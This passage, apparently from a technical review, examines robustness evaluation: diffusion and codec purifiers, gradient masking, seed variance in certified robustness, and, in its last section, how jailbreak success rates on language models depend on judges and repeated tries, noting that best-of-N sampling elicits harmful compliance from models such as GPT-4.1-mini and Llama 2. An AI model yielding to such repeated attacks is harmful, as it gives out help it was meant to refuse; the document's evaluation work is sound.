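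Wesego and Rooshenas re-tested CLIPure, an optimisation-based purifier whose two versions had reported accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0%. The original attack had treated each update inside the purifier as a constant, so its gradient left out how the update changes with the input image. One software setting controls this, and it is off by default. With the full gradient restored, both versions scored 0.0%. EOT wouldn't have exposed the fault, because averaging many incomplete gradients still gives an incomplete gradient. Kassis and colleagues found a similar fault in MimicDiffusion, which had a reported accuracy of 92.67%. With corrected gradients and a majority vote over 128 copies, it scored 25.78%.

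TARO-2-AA kept 90.10% accuracy under DiffBreak's smoothed attack, while a version of DiffPure scored 0.0%. That test covered 64 images in each of three trials. The main TARO figures are averages over independent trials, so they don't show how many images would be classified correctly every time if submitted ten times.

*NADD* follows Lee and Kim's protocol on CIFAR-10, but its headline result, 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, was measured with AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found weaker than PGD against random purifiers. The method adds more noise than DiffPure and then steers the image back to within a set distance of the input. *NADD* states that the improvement doesn't rely on obscured gradients, but it also conjectures that the extra noise matters for "deceiving white-box attacks". Testing it against an attack with access to the noise would show how much of the 44.23% depends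 on that deception.

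## Whether a better reconstruction means a more robust prediction

Measurements on diffusion purifiers mostly contradict the idea that a reconstruction closer to the clean image gives a more robust prediction. The idea follows from the usual explanation of purification as recovering the clean image, which is how Nie and colleagues described DiffPure. If the idea held, evaluators could check reconstruction quality instead of running a compute-intensive attack.

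### Purified images end up further from the originals

Liu and Wei attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255, purified them, and measured how far the results were from the clean originals. They tested DiffPure and two variants, one that skips the initial noise and one that adds no noise while denoising. Before purification, the attacked images had an ℓ2 distance of about 1.1 from the clean ones and a structural similarity of about 0.965, where 1 means identical. The last column gives robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the purifier's noise.

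| Purifier | ℓ2 distance after purification | Structural similarity after purification | Robust accuracy, noise known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DiffPure | 3.64 | 0.796 | 23.7% |
| No noise at the start | 3.08 | 0.837 | 34.9% |
| No noise while denoising | 2.81 | 0.869 | 10.9% |

Ordinary DiffPure more than tripled the distance from the original image, from 1.08 to 3.64. Little of this increase was due to the attack, since the distance also rose from 1.00 to 3.60 for images with harmless random noise of the same size. The purifier redraws fine detail in any image it receives, and this changes the image more than the attack did. Purification brings an image closer to the original only if the damage is much larger. Random noise of up to 128/255 put images 16.1 from the original, and purification reduced that distance to 9.3.

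Closeness doesn't rank the three purifiers either. The one with the closest reconstructions has the lowest robust accuracy.

A purified image could differ from its original and still look like a natural photograph. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) tests for this by comparing two collections of images, using features from a trained network. A lower FID means the collections are more alike. Purification lowered the FID between attacked and clean images, but a lower FID didn't reliably mean greater robustness. For the variant with no noise at the start, the FID worsened from 0.150 to 0.201 as the number of denoising steps rose from 20 to 150, while robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

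Similarity of content was also a poor guide to robust accuracy. Liu and Wei measured it with CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. Ordinary DiffPure with 10 steps moved attacked images closer to their originals on this measure, but robust accuracy was 0.1%. Robust accuracy was 35.3% with 150 steps, even though the images moved further from their originals.

### How much the purifier shrinks differences

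Liu and Wei propose a different explanation, based on what happens to neighbouring images. Once the noise is fixed, the purifier f is an ordinary function. An evaluator can then purify a clean image x₀ and a slightly altered copy x₀ + η and compare the two results. The compression rate is

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|f(x_0+\eta)-f(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

A rate of 0.25 means that purification shrinks the difference to a quarter of its size. Liu and Wei average the rate over random perturbations as large as the attack's budget, so the calculation requires no gradients.

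The purified clean image f(x₀) can be far from x₀ as long as the classifier still labels it correctly. The attack then fails if purification brings the altered copy close enough to f(x₀). Purification shrank a cloud of altered copies around one image from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24 when the noise was fixed, but expanded it to 3.28 when each copy got fresh noise.

The table lists the 15 settings they tested, from the weakest compression to the strongest.

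| Compression rate | Purifier | Steps | Robust accuracy, noise known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.641 | No noise while denoising | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.552 | Ordinary DiffPure | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.499 | No noise while denoising | 20 | 0.4% |
| 0.461 | No noise at the start | 10 | 0.6% |
| 0.420 | Ordinary DiffPure | 20 | 1.0% |
| 0.364 | No noise while denoising | 50 | 2.2% |
| 0.355 | No noise at the start | 20 | 3.5% |
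| 0.299 | Ordinary DiffPure | 50 | 8.6% |
| 0.281 | No noise while denoising | 100 | 10.9% |
| 0.248 | No noise at the start | 50 | 18.5% |
| 0.241 | No noise while denoising | 150 | 15.6% |
| 0.231 | Ordinary DiffPure | 100 | 23.7% |
| 0.201 | Ordinary DiffPure | 150 | 35.3% |
| 0.195 | No noise at the start | 100 | 34.9% |
| 0.177 | No noise at the start | 150 | 43.0% |

All three purifiers lie close to the same curve. Ordinary DiffPure at 150 steps and the variant without starting noise at 100 steps have similar rates (0.201 and 0.195) and almost equal robust accuracies (35.3% and 34.9%), but their FIDs are quite different (0.139 and 0.184).

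The curve can be explained by how much the attack shrinks before it reaches the classifier. At a rate of 0.231, a change of 8/255 in the input becomes a change of about 1.8/255 at the classifier. Liu and Wei measured how large a perturbation each image needs before the classifier gets it wrong, and used this to calculate the share of images that should withstand the shrunken attack. For 100 steps, they predicted 26.0% for ordinary DiffPure (23.7% measured), 10.6% without denoising noise (10.9% measured) and 40.9% without starting noise (34.9% measured).

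The last error is too large to be due to chance on 1,000 images. Such predictions are likely to be too high because the rate is an average over random directions, while an attacker can pick a direction that the purifier shrinks less. Liu and Wei's analysis implies that such directions exist, since the purifier mostly removes changes that make a picture look unnatural and largely preserves changes that lead from one natural image towards another. On ImageNet they predicted 42.2% accuracy, but their BPDA attack with known noise had already reduced the accuracy of what appears to be the same purifier to 29.5%. Screening purifiers by compression rate takes little compute, but it can't replace an attack.

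A low rate alone also doesn't make a purifier useful. A purifier that returned the same picture for every input would have a rate of 0, but the classifier would then give every image the same label. Liu and Wei therefore want purifiers to combine strong compression with high accuracy on purified clean images.

### The noise level changes both accuracies

Better reconstruction and more robust prediction conflict in practice. Li and colleagues varied how much noise DiffPure adds before denoising, and attacked each version with the same PGD and EOT settings as before. The attacker didn't know the noise. To save computation, Li and colleagues used only five denoising steps, which add no noise of their own.

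| Noise steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| 110 | 91.21% | 43.75% |
| 120 | 91.01% | 44.53% |
| 130 | 89.84% | 47.85% |
| 140 | 89.45% | 48.43% |
| 150 | 87.89% | 49.02% |

With 512 images, the differences between neighbouring rows are too small to mean much, but the trend is steady. From the first row to the last, clean accuracy falls by 4.5 points and robust accuracy rises by 6.9.

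Which setting is better depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. Overall accuracy, which counts all errors equally, is higher with 150 steps than with 100 only when attackers have altered more than about 40% of the incoming images. An operator who faces few attacks might still prefer 150 if each successful one would do serious harm.

Robust accuracy can't keep rising as the noise increases, because an image that the classifier gets wrong without an attack doesn't count as robust. *DiffAttack* found that a moderate amount of noise worked best. Less noise made the attack easier, and more noise lowered clean accuracy.

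The denoising method affects accuracy too. Li and colleagues measured only 68.75% clean and 31.25% robust accuracy with 100 noise steps and five denoising steps that do add noise, so you can't identify the defence from the noise level alone either.

*PurSAMERE* (2026) reports a steeper trade-off for a purifier that minimises expected reconstruction error. As its purification radius increased from 2 to 3, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.18% to 85.68%, while accuracy under BPDA rose from 48.17% to 69.08%. No single setting achieves both 91% clean accuracy and 69% robust accuracy, so a reader needs both accuracies and the radius that produced them to interpret either one. The same table lists DiffPure at 16.8%, but Liu and colleagues obtained that figure with exact gradients rather than BPDA, so it isn't comparable with PurSAMERE's BPDA results.

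### Realistic reconstructions from image compression

Image codecs such as JPEG also rebuild their input: they discard detail to save space and decode an approximation of the picture. Newer codecs do this with neural networks. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested several codecs as purifiers on ImageNet.

Reconstruction quality can be judged by distortion or by realism. Distortion is the average distance between an image and its own reconstruction. Realism is how closely the reconstructions, taken together, resemble natural images. Low distortion and realism can conflict, because a codec that has discarded the texture of a tree's leaves can make the picture look natural only by inventing new texture, which may not match the original.

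One codec, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, so Räber and colleagues could compare low and high realism in the same network. The table shows accuracy on 5,000 images at a budget of 4/255, with PGD attacking the codec and classifier together.

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
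| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

High realism was more accurate than low realism under every attack, but it also started with a 16-point lead on clean images. That lead explains part of the advantage, but probably not all of it, because accuracy after 400 steps was 31% of its clean value with high realism and 17% with low realism.

The table also shows that ten PGD steps are far too few. But Räber and colleagues used ten-step attacks for most of their other PGD results, including the 35.88% for CRDR, which they describe as comparable to diffusion purifiers.

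They took more care in checking for gradient masking. Hyperprior, a codec trained for low distortion, kept 78.84% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, about the same as without an attack. Several tests showed that this was an illusion:

- They raised the budget to 16/255 and ran 400 steps. Both versions of CRDR fell to 1.3% or less, as they should under a working attack, but Hyperprior stayed at 77.84%.
- They replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers. Its accuracy barely changed, so the real gradient had been no more useful than noise.
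- They trained a second network to imitate each codec and computed gradients through the imitation, which is a refined form of BPDA. Hyperprior's accuracy at 4/255 fell to 0.98%. High-realism CRDR kept 47.62%, compared with 35.88% under ordinary PGD, so for CRDR the real gradients worked better.

The Hyperprior codec, for example, reconstructs images faithfully but gives no protection. The classifier correctly labelled 78.73% of the clean images that Hyperprior reconstructed, close to the 80.64% it achieved without a codec. The codec evidently preserved most of what the classifier needs, but also most of the perturbation.

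Räber and colleagues conclude that realism, not gradient masking, makes attacks harder. This is plausible for the difference between the two CRDR versions, because the loss around attacked images varied about equally for both, with standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.32. But the standard deviation for the classifier alone was 0.05, so both versions may mask gradients to some extent.

Räber and colleagues' experiments with repeated compression support the same conclusion. When they compressed each image with JPEG 50 times, accuracy at 8/255 was 67.92% if the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% if the attacker used only one. Attacks on repeated CRDR also worked better when they used fewer rounds than the defence. The 19.22% for a single round is therefore probably still too high. When they placed CRDR in front of eleven adversarially trained networks from RobustBench,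 it lowered the accuracy of every one, with or without an attack.

The benefit of realism seems to conflict with Liu and Wei's results, since FID, the usual measure of realism, didn't track robustness in their experiments. One possible explanation is that realism mainly helps the classifier recognise the reconstruction and has less effect on how much the purifier shrinks perturbations. Measuring CRDR's compression rate at both realism settings would test this.

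### Detectors that rely on reconstruction error

Some detectors of AI-generated images rebuild a picture with a generative model and measure the error, on the theory that the model reproduces generated images more accurately than real photographs. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) attacked three such detectors. DIRE compares pixels after a full pass through a diffusion model, LaRE² measures the error of a single denoising step on a compressed version of the image, and AEROBLADE uses only the encoder and decoder that some generators contain.

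Jiang and colleagues tested each detector on four image generators, with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated pictures per generator. They used the APGD attack with 100 steps and a budget of 8/255. Without an attack the detectors were reliable, and DIRE was almost perfect on pictures from the generator used in its training. For the transferred attacks in the table, the attacker computed the perturbations on a different detector and knew neither the target's detection method nor the generator used in its training.

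| Detector | White-box attack | Transferred attacks | No attack, after diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE | near 0% | 49.3% and 52.0% | 62.8% |
| LaRE² | near 0% | 49.9% and 50.4% | 51.1% |
| AEROBLADE | near 0% | 50.0% and 50.0% | 53.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on these balanced sets, but the white-box attacker could make the detectors mislabel almost every picture, real or generated. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy was 50% under transferred attacks because the detectors tended to give every picture the same label. Average accuracy is the same whether a detector calls everything "real" and misses all the fakes or calls everything "generated" and catches them all, so an evaluation needs to report the error rates for real and generated pictures separately.

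The detectors are fragile because the error they measure is small. Jiang and colleagues compared the change that the attack causes in a detector's error measurements φ with the original size of those measurements:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\|\phi(x_{\text{adv}})-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

For DIRE, ρ averaged about 0.9, so the attack changed the measurements by nearly their original size. Random noise with the same budget did far less damage and left DIRE about 85% accurate on pictures from FLUX, one of the four generators.

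Purification can't fix this, because it removes the evidence that distinguishes real photographs from generated images. A purified photograph is also the output of a generative model, which is why accuracy dropped even on images that nobody had attacked.

After adversarial training, DIRE's robust accuracy stayed between 0% and 3.4%, while LaRE²'s reached 23.1% to 90.3%, depending on the generator. But to save computation, Jiang and colleagues trained DIRE on perturbed error measurements instead of perturbed pictures, so full adversarial training might work better. LaRE²'s classifier also receives the picture itself, so the 90.3% may not show that reconstruction error can be made robust.

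## Ten networks that differ only in their training seed

Most of the figures so far describe one trained network each. Few researchers measure how much the result changes when they retrain with a new seed (training-seed variance), because every seed requires a full training run. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained a small network ten times, changing only the seed, and counted the test images on which they could prove each network robust. On handwritten digits, the best and worst networks were up to 83 percentage points apart. They conclude that published improvements in this kind of robustness are probably unconvincing. That follows only if other networks vary as much, but networks trained for robustness usually vary by less than one point.

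### How a verifier proves robustness

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a proof shows that no allowed change alters the correct answer. An attack tries one altered image after another, whereas a verifier covers all the allowed images at once. For an image x with correct label y, the verifier has to show that the score for y stays above every other score:

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\big[s_y(x+\delta)-s_j(x+\delta)\big]>0\quad\text{for every wrong class } j$$

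Finding this minimum exactly is impractical for most networks, so verifiers calculate a lower bound on it. If that bound is positive, the proof is complete.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network can take. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) illustrates it with a toy network that computes 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU gives a value between 0 and 2. Subtracting that value from 2 also gives a result between 0 and 2. This proves, without testing individual inputs, that the output is never negative for inputs in that range.

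Interval bounds are often too loose because they ignore how values depend on each other. For any x between −1 and 1, x − x is 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. Better verifiers use tighter bounds and split hard problems into cases, such as a ReLU's input being negative or positive. With unlimited time, this "branch and bound" procedure settles every image. But the number of cases can grow exponentially, so evaluators set a time limit and count any image still unsettled at the limit as uncertified.

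Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier, much as measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. For one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 2/255, Mao and colleagues certified 0.62% of images with intervals alone, 23.31% with tighter bounds and 64.41% with branch and bound. The network's accuracy under attack was 67.69%, so its true robust accuracy on these images lies between 64.41% and 67.69%.

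That network was trained with certified training, which includes such bounds in the training loss to make proofs easier. An adversarially trained network kept 72.41% accuracy under attack at the same budget, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A network can therefore have low certified accuracy because it is hard to analyse, even if it is also hard to attack.

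A proof also relies on correct software. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with hidden adversarial examples, and it exposed a bug in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Le and Cao used. (α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025.)

### The experiment

Le and Cao used MNIST digits and a NASA collection of pictures of the Martian surface, which the networks classified as frost or no frost. They converted the Mars pictures to greyscale and shrank them to the size of MNIST digits. For each dataset, they trained ten four-layer ResNets, a common type of image network, using seeds 10, 20 and so on up to 100. They used ordinary training, with no adversarial examples and no bounds in the loss. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

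| Dataset | Budget ε | Mean share certified | Standard deviation over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points |
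| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Accuracy on unaltered images hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 points on Mars frost.

The budgets are tiny. The middle MNIST budget is at most 1.8/255, and the largest Mars budget is less than a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, too small for an ordinary image file to record. Le and Cao's definition requires only that the network's answer stay the same, not that it be correct. This hardly matters on MNIST, but the Mars networks mislabel about 16% of images, so their certified share may include some wrong answers.

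### Whether a lucky seed stays lucky

Le and Cao tested whether training ten networks and keeping the best would be a reliable response to such a spread. They split the 100 images into two halves and compared each network's score on one half with its score on the other. On MNIST the correlation was between 0.966 and 0.989, so networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On Mars frost it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834, depending on the budget. Le and Cao conclude that a seed that does well on one set of images can't be relied on to do well on another.

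The Mars result is weaker evidence than it appears. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. Each half also contains only 50 images, and the noise in such small samples lowers the correlation even if some networks really are more robust than others. For a test made up of two halves with correlation r, the share of the variation between networks that would carry over to new images is roughly

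$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

At r = 0.31 this is 47%, so about half of the variation between the Mars networks was probably real. On MNIST the share is at least 98%, so the spread is a real difference between the trained networks, and testing more images wouldn't remove it.

### Why the spread was so large

On MNIST, the mean certified share drops from 81.6% to 22.3% as the budget ε rises from 0.006 to 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A small difference in robustness therefore has a large effect on the share. If a new seed simply shifts the whole curve left or right, a typical shift of 0.001 would be enough to produce the 28.9-point spread. The budget that a network can provably withstand may then vary by only about a seventh from seed to seed.

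*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured distances to adversarial examples for ordinary and adversarially trained MNIST networks, with five seeds for each kind. The distance for a given image varied less between seeds than distances varied between images within one network. This is consistent with modest shifts between seeds, but it doesn't show how large they are.

Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on Mars frost. This stopping rule keeps the accuracies close together, which exaggerates the contrast when they describe the certified spread on MNIST as 360 to 500 times the accuracy spread. It also means the networks may have trained for different lengths of time, which could affect how many images the verifier can certify.

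Finally, part of the spread may come from the verifier. Le and Cao report how many images were certified, but not how many of the others had adversarial examples and how many ran out of time. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) tested a small, ordinarily trained MNIST network at many budgets, and the area under its curve implies that one standard verifier could prove robustness up to about 0.034 for the average image. That is nearly five times Le and Cao's middle budget, and the verifier didn't use branch and bound. Le and Cao's ResNets are different networks, but many of the uncertified digits probably had no adversarial example within the budget. Running PGD on those digits would help settle this. If PGD found no adversarial example for most of them, the seed would mainly be changing how easy the networks are to verify.

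### The comparison with 11 published papers

Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness and recorded the largest improvement in each, which ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. All 11 improvements are smaller than the largest spread on either dataset. They used a chi-square test to check whether ten seeds were enough to establish this. For MNIST, the spread is clearly larger than 9.85 points. For Mars frost, it is significantly larger than the second-biggest improvement, 8.5 points (p = 0.046), but not significantly larger than the biggest (p = 0.17).

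The Mars test used the budget with the largest spread of the six. At the other five budgets, the spread was 4.9 to 6.3 points, less than the improvement in five of the 11 papers. A p-value of 0.046 is weak evidence when it comes from a result selected as the most favourable of six.

A more serious problem is that Le and Cao measured the spread on their own networks, while the improvements come from other people's. The surveyed papers mostly train networks to be robust or easy to certify. To judge their improvements, we need to know how much those networks vary, which Le and Cao didn't measure.

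They also state that none of the 11 papers reports its uncertainty, but at least one does. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which has the 9.85-point improvement, gives means and standard deviations over five runs in an appendix and describes the spread as very small. It also says that plain IBP training can vary a lot with the starting weights, because the bounds are very loose at first and the training loss gives little guidance. Its method, CROWN-IBP, starts with tighter bounds to avoid this.

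### Seed spreads in networks trained for robustness

Several other groups have retrained robust networks with new seeds. Mao and colleagues retrained networks for six certified training methods in five settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retrained the best configurations from a large search in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). *On the Paradox of Certified Training* reports IBP training with ten seeds on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For adversarial training, *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs on CIFAR-10, and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports three against attacks that change only a few pixels.

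| Source | Training | Seeds | Standard deviation of certified or robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | certified, six methods | 3 | 0.03–0.68 points |
| Kaulen and colleagues | certified | 3 | up to about 0.5 points |
| *On the Paradox of Certified Training* | certified, convolutional networks | 10 | 0.56 and 0.86 points |
| *On the Paradox of Certified Training* | certified, fully connected networks | 10 | 1.82 and 2.45 points |
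| *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification* | adversarial | 5 | 0.13 and 0.18 points |
| *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks* | adversarial | 3 | 0.2–0.7 points |
| Le and Cao | ordinary | 10 | 4.9–28.9 points |

Three seeds give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation, but Mao and colleagues' twelve CIFAR-10 results can be pooled. The pooled standard deviation is 0.39 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.30 to 0.54, if the true value is similar for all twelve. Le and Cao's largest spread is more than 70 times as big.

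*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) suggests one reason for the difference. It compared pairs of networks with different starting weights to see which image changes had little effect on each network. These changes were similar at every layer for adversarially trained pairs, but not always for ordinarily trained pairs. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for robustness, so a network's robustness depends largely on its starting weights and data order.

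If the spread is 0.39 points, the difference between two training runs has a standard deviation of 0.55 points (0.39 × √2). Even the smallest improvement in the survey, 2.04 points, would then be hard to attribute to the seed. The same improvement would be much less convincing for a small fully connected network with a spread of 2.45 points. Le and Cao are right that authors should report the spread, but their figures don't show that the 11 improvements are noise.

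### Seed spreads in ordinary accuracy and language models

Ordinary accuracy varies little between seeds, but trying enough of them can still produce an impressive score. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. The standard deviation was 0.23 points, less than the sampling error of 0.30 points for a test set of 10,000 images. But the best seed scored 90.83% and the worst 89.01%, a gap that Picard says many researchers would consider a significant improvement. On ImageNet, 50 seeds gave standard deviations of about 0.1 points. These figures probably understate the effect of the seed, because all the runs for each type of network started from the same pretrained weights.

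Researchers can pick a lucky seed without meaning to. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* reports certified accuracies of 74% and 86.8% for two MNIST networks trained with IBP. In its ten-seed test, each figure was the highest of ten, and the means were 70.7% and 86.1%. The paper's explanation is that its other training settings were tuned with the seed that produced the reported figures.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a much larger spread when they trained a language model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They put the test's sampling error at ±3.4 points and describe the variation from training as roughly twice as large. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs exceeded every effect of data or training method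 they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

Three runs are too few to measure this spread well, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the standard deviation. Two runs almost agreed and one was far lower, so occasional failed runs may describe the spread better than steady noise. Other measurements hardly varied, as all three models reasoned in Greek and their typical reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words. The seed spread therefore has to be measured separately for each quantity, as it does for clean and certified accuracy in Le and Cao's networks.

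### How many trainings a comparison needs

Suppose that two training methods both have Le and Cao's largest spread, and that researchers train ten networks with each. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{28.9^2}{10}+\frac{28.9^2}{10}}\approx 12.9\ \text{points}$$

One method would have to beat the other by more than 25 points for the difference to be significant. If the spread were 0.39 points, the standard error would be 0.17 points.

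Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of trainings n per method needed to detect a true difference Δ when the seed spread is σ:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 1.28 to a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The table applies the formula to spreads from this section.

| Seed spread σ | Example | Trainings per method for a 2-point difference | For a 10-point difference |
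|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | certified training, largest spread in *CTBENCH* | 3 | 1 |
| 2.45 points | certified training, fully connected network | 32 | 2 |
| 4.4 points | language model reasoning in Greek | 102 | 5 |
| 11.8 points | ordinary training, Mars frost | about 730 | 30 |
| 28.9 points | ordinary training, MNIST | about 4,400 | 176 |

The smallest run counts are too optimistic because the formula assumes that σ is known, and a spread can't be estimated from one run. But five runs are often enough for adversarial training. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, the new method averaged 54.91% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 52.6% for standard adversarial training. With five runs each, the standard error of that 2.3-point difference is 0.1 points.

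Estimating one method's average accuracy precisely can take many more runs. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) studies classifiers that label many noisy copies of an image and take a vote. Across nine trainings per setting on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of clean accuracy ranged from 0.40 to 1.86 points. According to the paper, the steadiest setting would need 16 trainings to bring the standard error of the mean down to 0.1 points, and the most variable would need roughly 400.

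### Claims about a model and claims about a method

Whether the extra training runs are necessary depends on the claim. "This network has 73.71% robust accuracy" is a claim about one set of weights, so its uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of images and the strength of the attack. Training more networks with other seeds wouldn't change this one. Likewise, a certificate remains valid for its network and image however badly the other nine networks did.

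A claim that a training method improves robustness applies to every network the method might produce, so testing it requires several training runs. *StudentSim* (2026), a paper on language models that imitate students, calls the spread in results between such runs "method-level variance". It reports this spread only for its own method, because the other models in the comparison were already trained and had no training seeds to vary.

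Each row on RobustBench describes one trained model, though readers often treat it as evidence for the method behind it. If the standard deviation across seeds is between 0.13 and 0.7 points, as in the adversarial training studies above, the difference between two single training runs would have a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.0 points from the seed alone. The leader's 2.1-point advantage over third place would then probably reflect more than the seed, but the 0.38-point gap between fourth and fifth place might not. These standard deviations may not apply to the much larger networks at the top of the leaderboard.

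Le and Cao advise against choosing the best seed because this treats the seed as a setting to tune after seeing the test results. Their objection is a good one if the best result is then reported as the method's performance. But someone who needs one robust network can reasonably train ten, choose the best on one set of images and report its certified accuracy on another. On MNIST, this would have given a much better network than training once.

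Retraining with new seeds isn't enough to make a comparison of methods fair, because tuning often affects the results more than the seed does. Mao and colleagues tuned CROWN-IBP, an older method used as a baseline for newer ones, and reached 57.11% certified and 67.60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues searched a wider range of settings for the same method and network design and reached 60.94% and 76.33%. The 3.8-point gain in certified accuracy is about ten times the typical seed spread. Both groups tuned on the test images, a common practice that Kaulen and colleagues show inflates the results.

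Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration in their search only once, so some "lucky" configurations looked better than they were. They therefore ignore differences of up to 0.5 points from earlier results, the largest standard deviation they found over three seeds. That threshold is too low for comparing single training runs. If the standard deviation were 0.5 points, two runs of the same method would differ by more than 0.5 points almost half the time.

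## Language models: attack success rates that depend on the judge and the number of tries

An evaluator can check an image classifier's answer against a label. A language model answers in free text, and most robustness tests ask whether an attacker can get it to comply with a request it should refuse, such as one for help with a crime. A set of harmful requests, or prompts, replaces the test images. A judge, usually another language model, reads each response and decides whether it is harmful. Evaluators then report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that the judge counts as successful, so a lower figure is better for the model:

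$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(r_i,q_i)$$

Here q_i is a request, r_i is the model's response to the attack, and J equals 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate usually counts requests, not individual attacks. One "attempt" can therefore cover a single message or thousands.

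For image classifiers, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. For language models, a fallible judge can label harmless responses as harmful and so inflate the measured attack success rate, which is then neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true rate.

Attacks on language models also have no equivalent of the perturbation budget. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that researchers almost always let the attacker write any text, because any input could elicit harmful output.

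### One try and many tries

Suppose attack A always works on 20% of the requests in a test set and never on the others, while attack B works 5% of the time on every request.

| Tries per request | Attack A succeeds at least once | Attack B succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |
| 50 | 20% | 92% |

A is four times as successful as B on one try and half as successful on ten, though neither attack has changed. If p_i is the chance that one try succeeds on request i, and the tries are independent, the success rate within k tries is

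$$\text{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Like worst-case-of-N accuracy for image purifiers, this rate depends on how the p_i are spread across requests as well as on their average.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed such a reversal in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They attacked GPT-4.1-mini with 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used prompt set. An attack that makes small random changes to the text was at first less successful than one that uses a specially trained model, but within 15 tries it was more successful. After 1,000 tries, the random-change attack had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and the trained-model attack on 75.2%.

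Papers sometimes compare an attack's success rate over many responses with another's success rate on a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper in which a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new attack drew 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the established attack got a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. The 58-point gap therefore doesn't show which attack is better.

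They also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The comparison is rough because the judges differed, but repetition alone seems to account for much of the success of such attacks.

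Sampling settings, which control how randomly a language model picks its words, matter for the same reason. When Chouldechova and colleagues increased the randomness, one-try success stayed near 20% except at the extreme settings, but success within 49 tries rose because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

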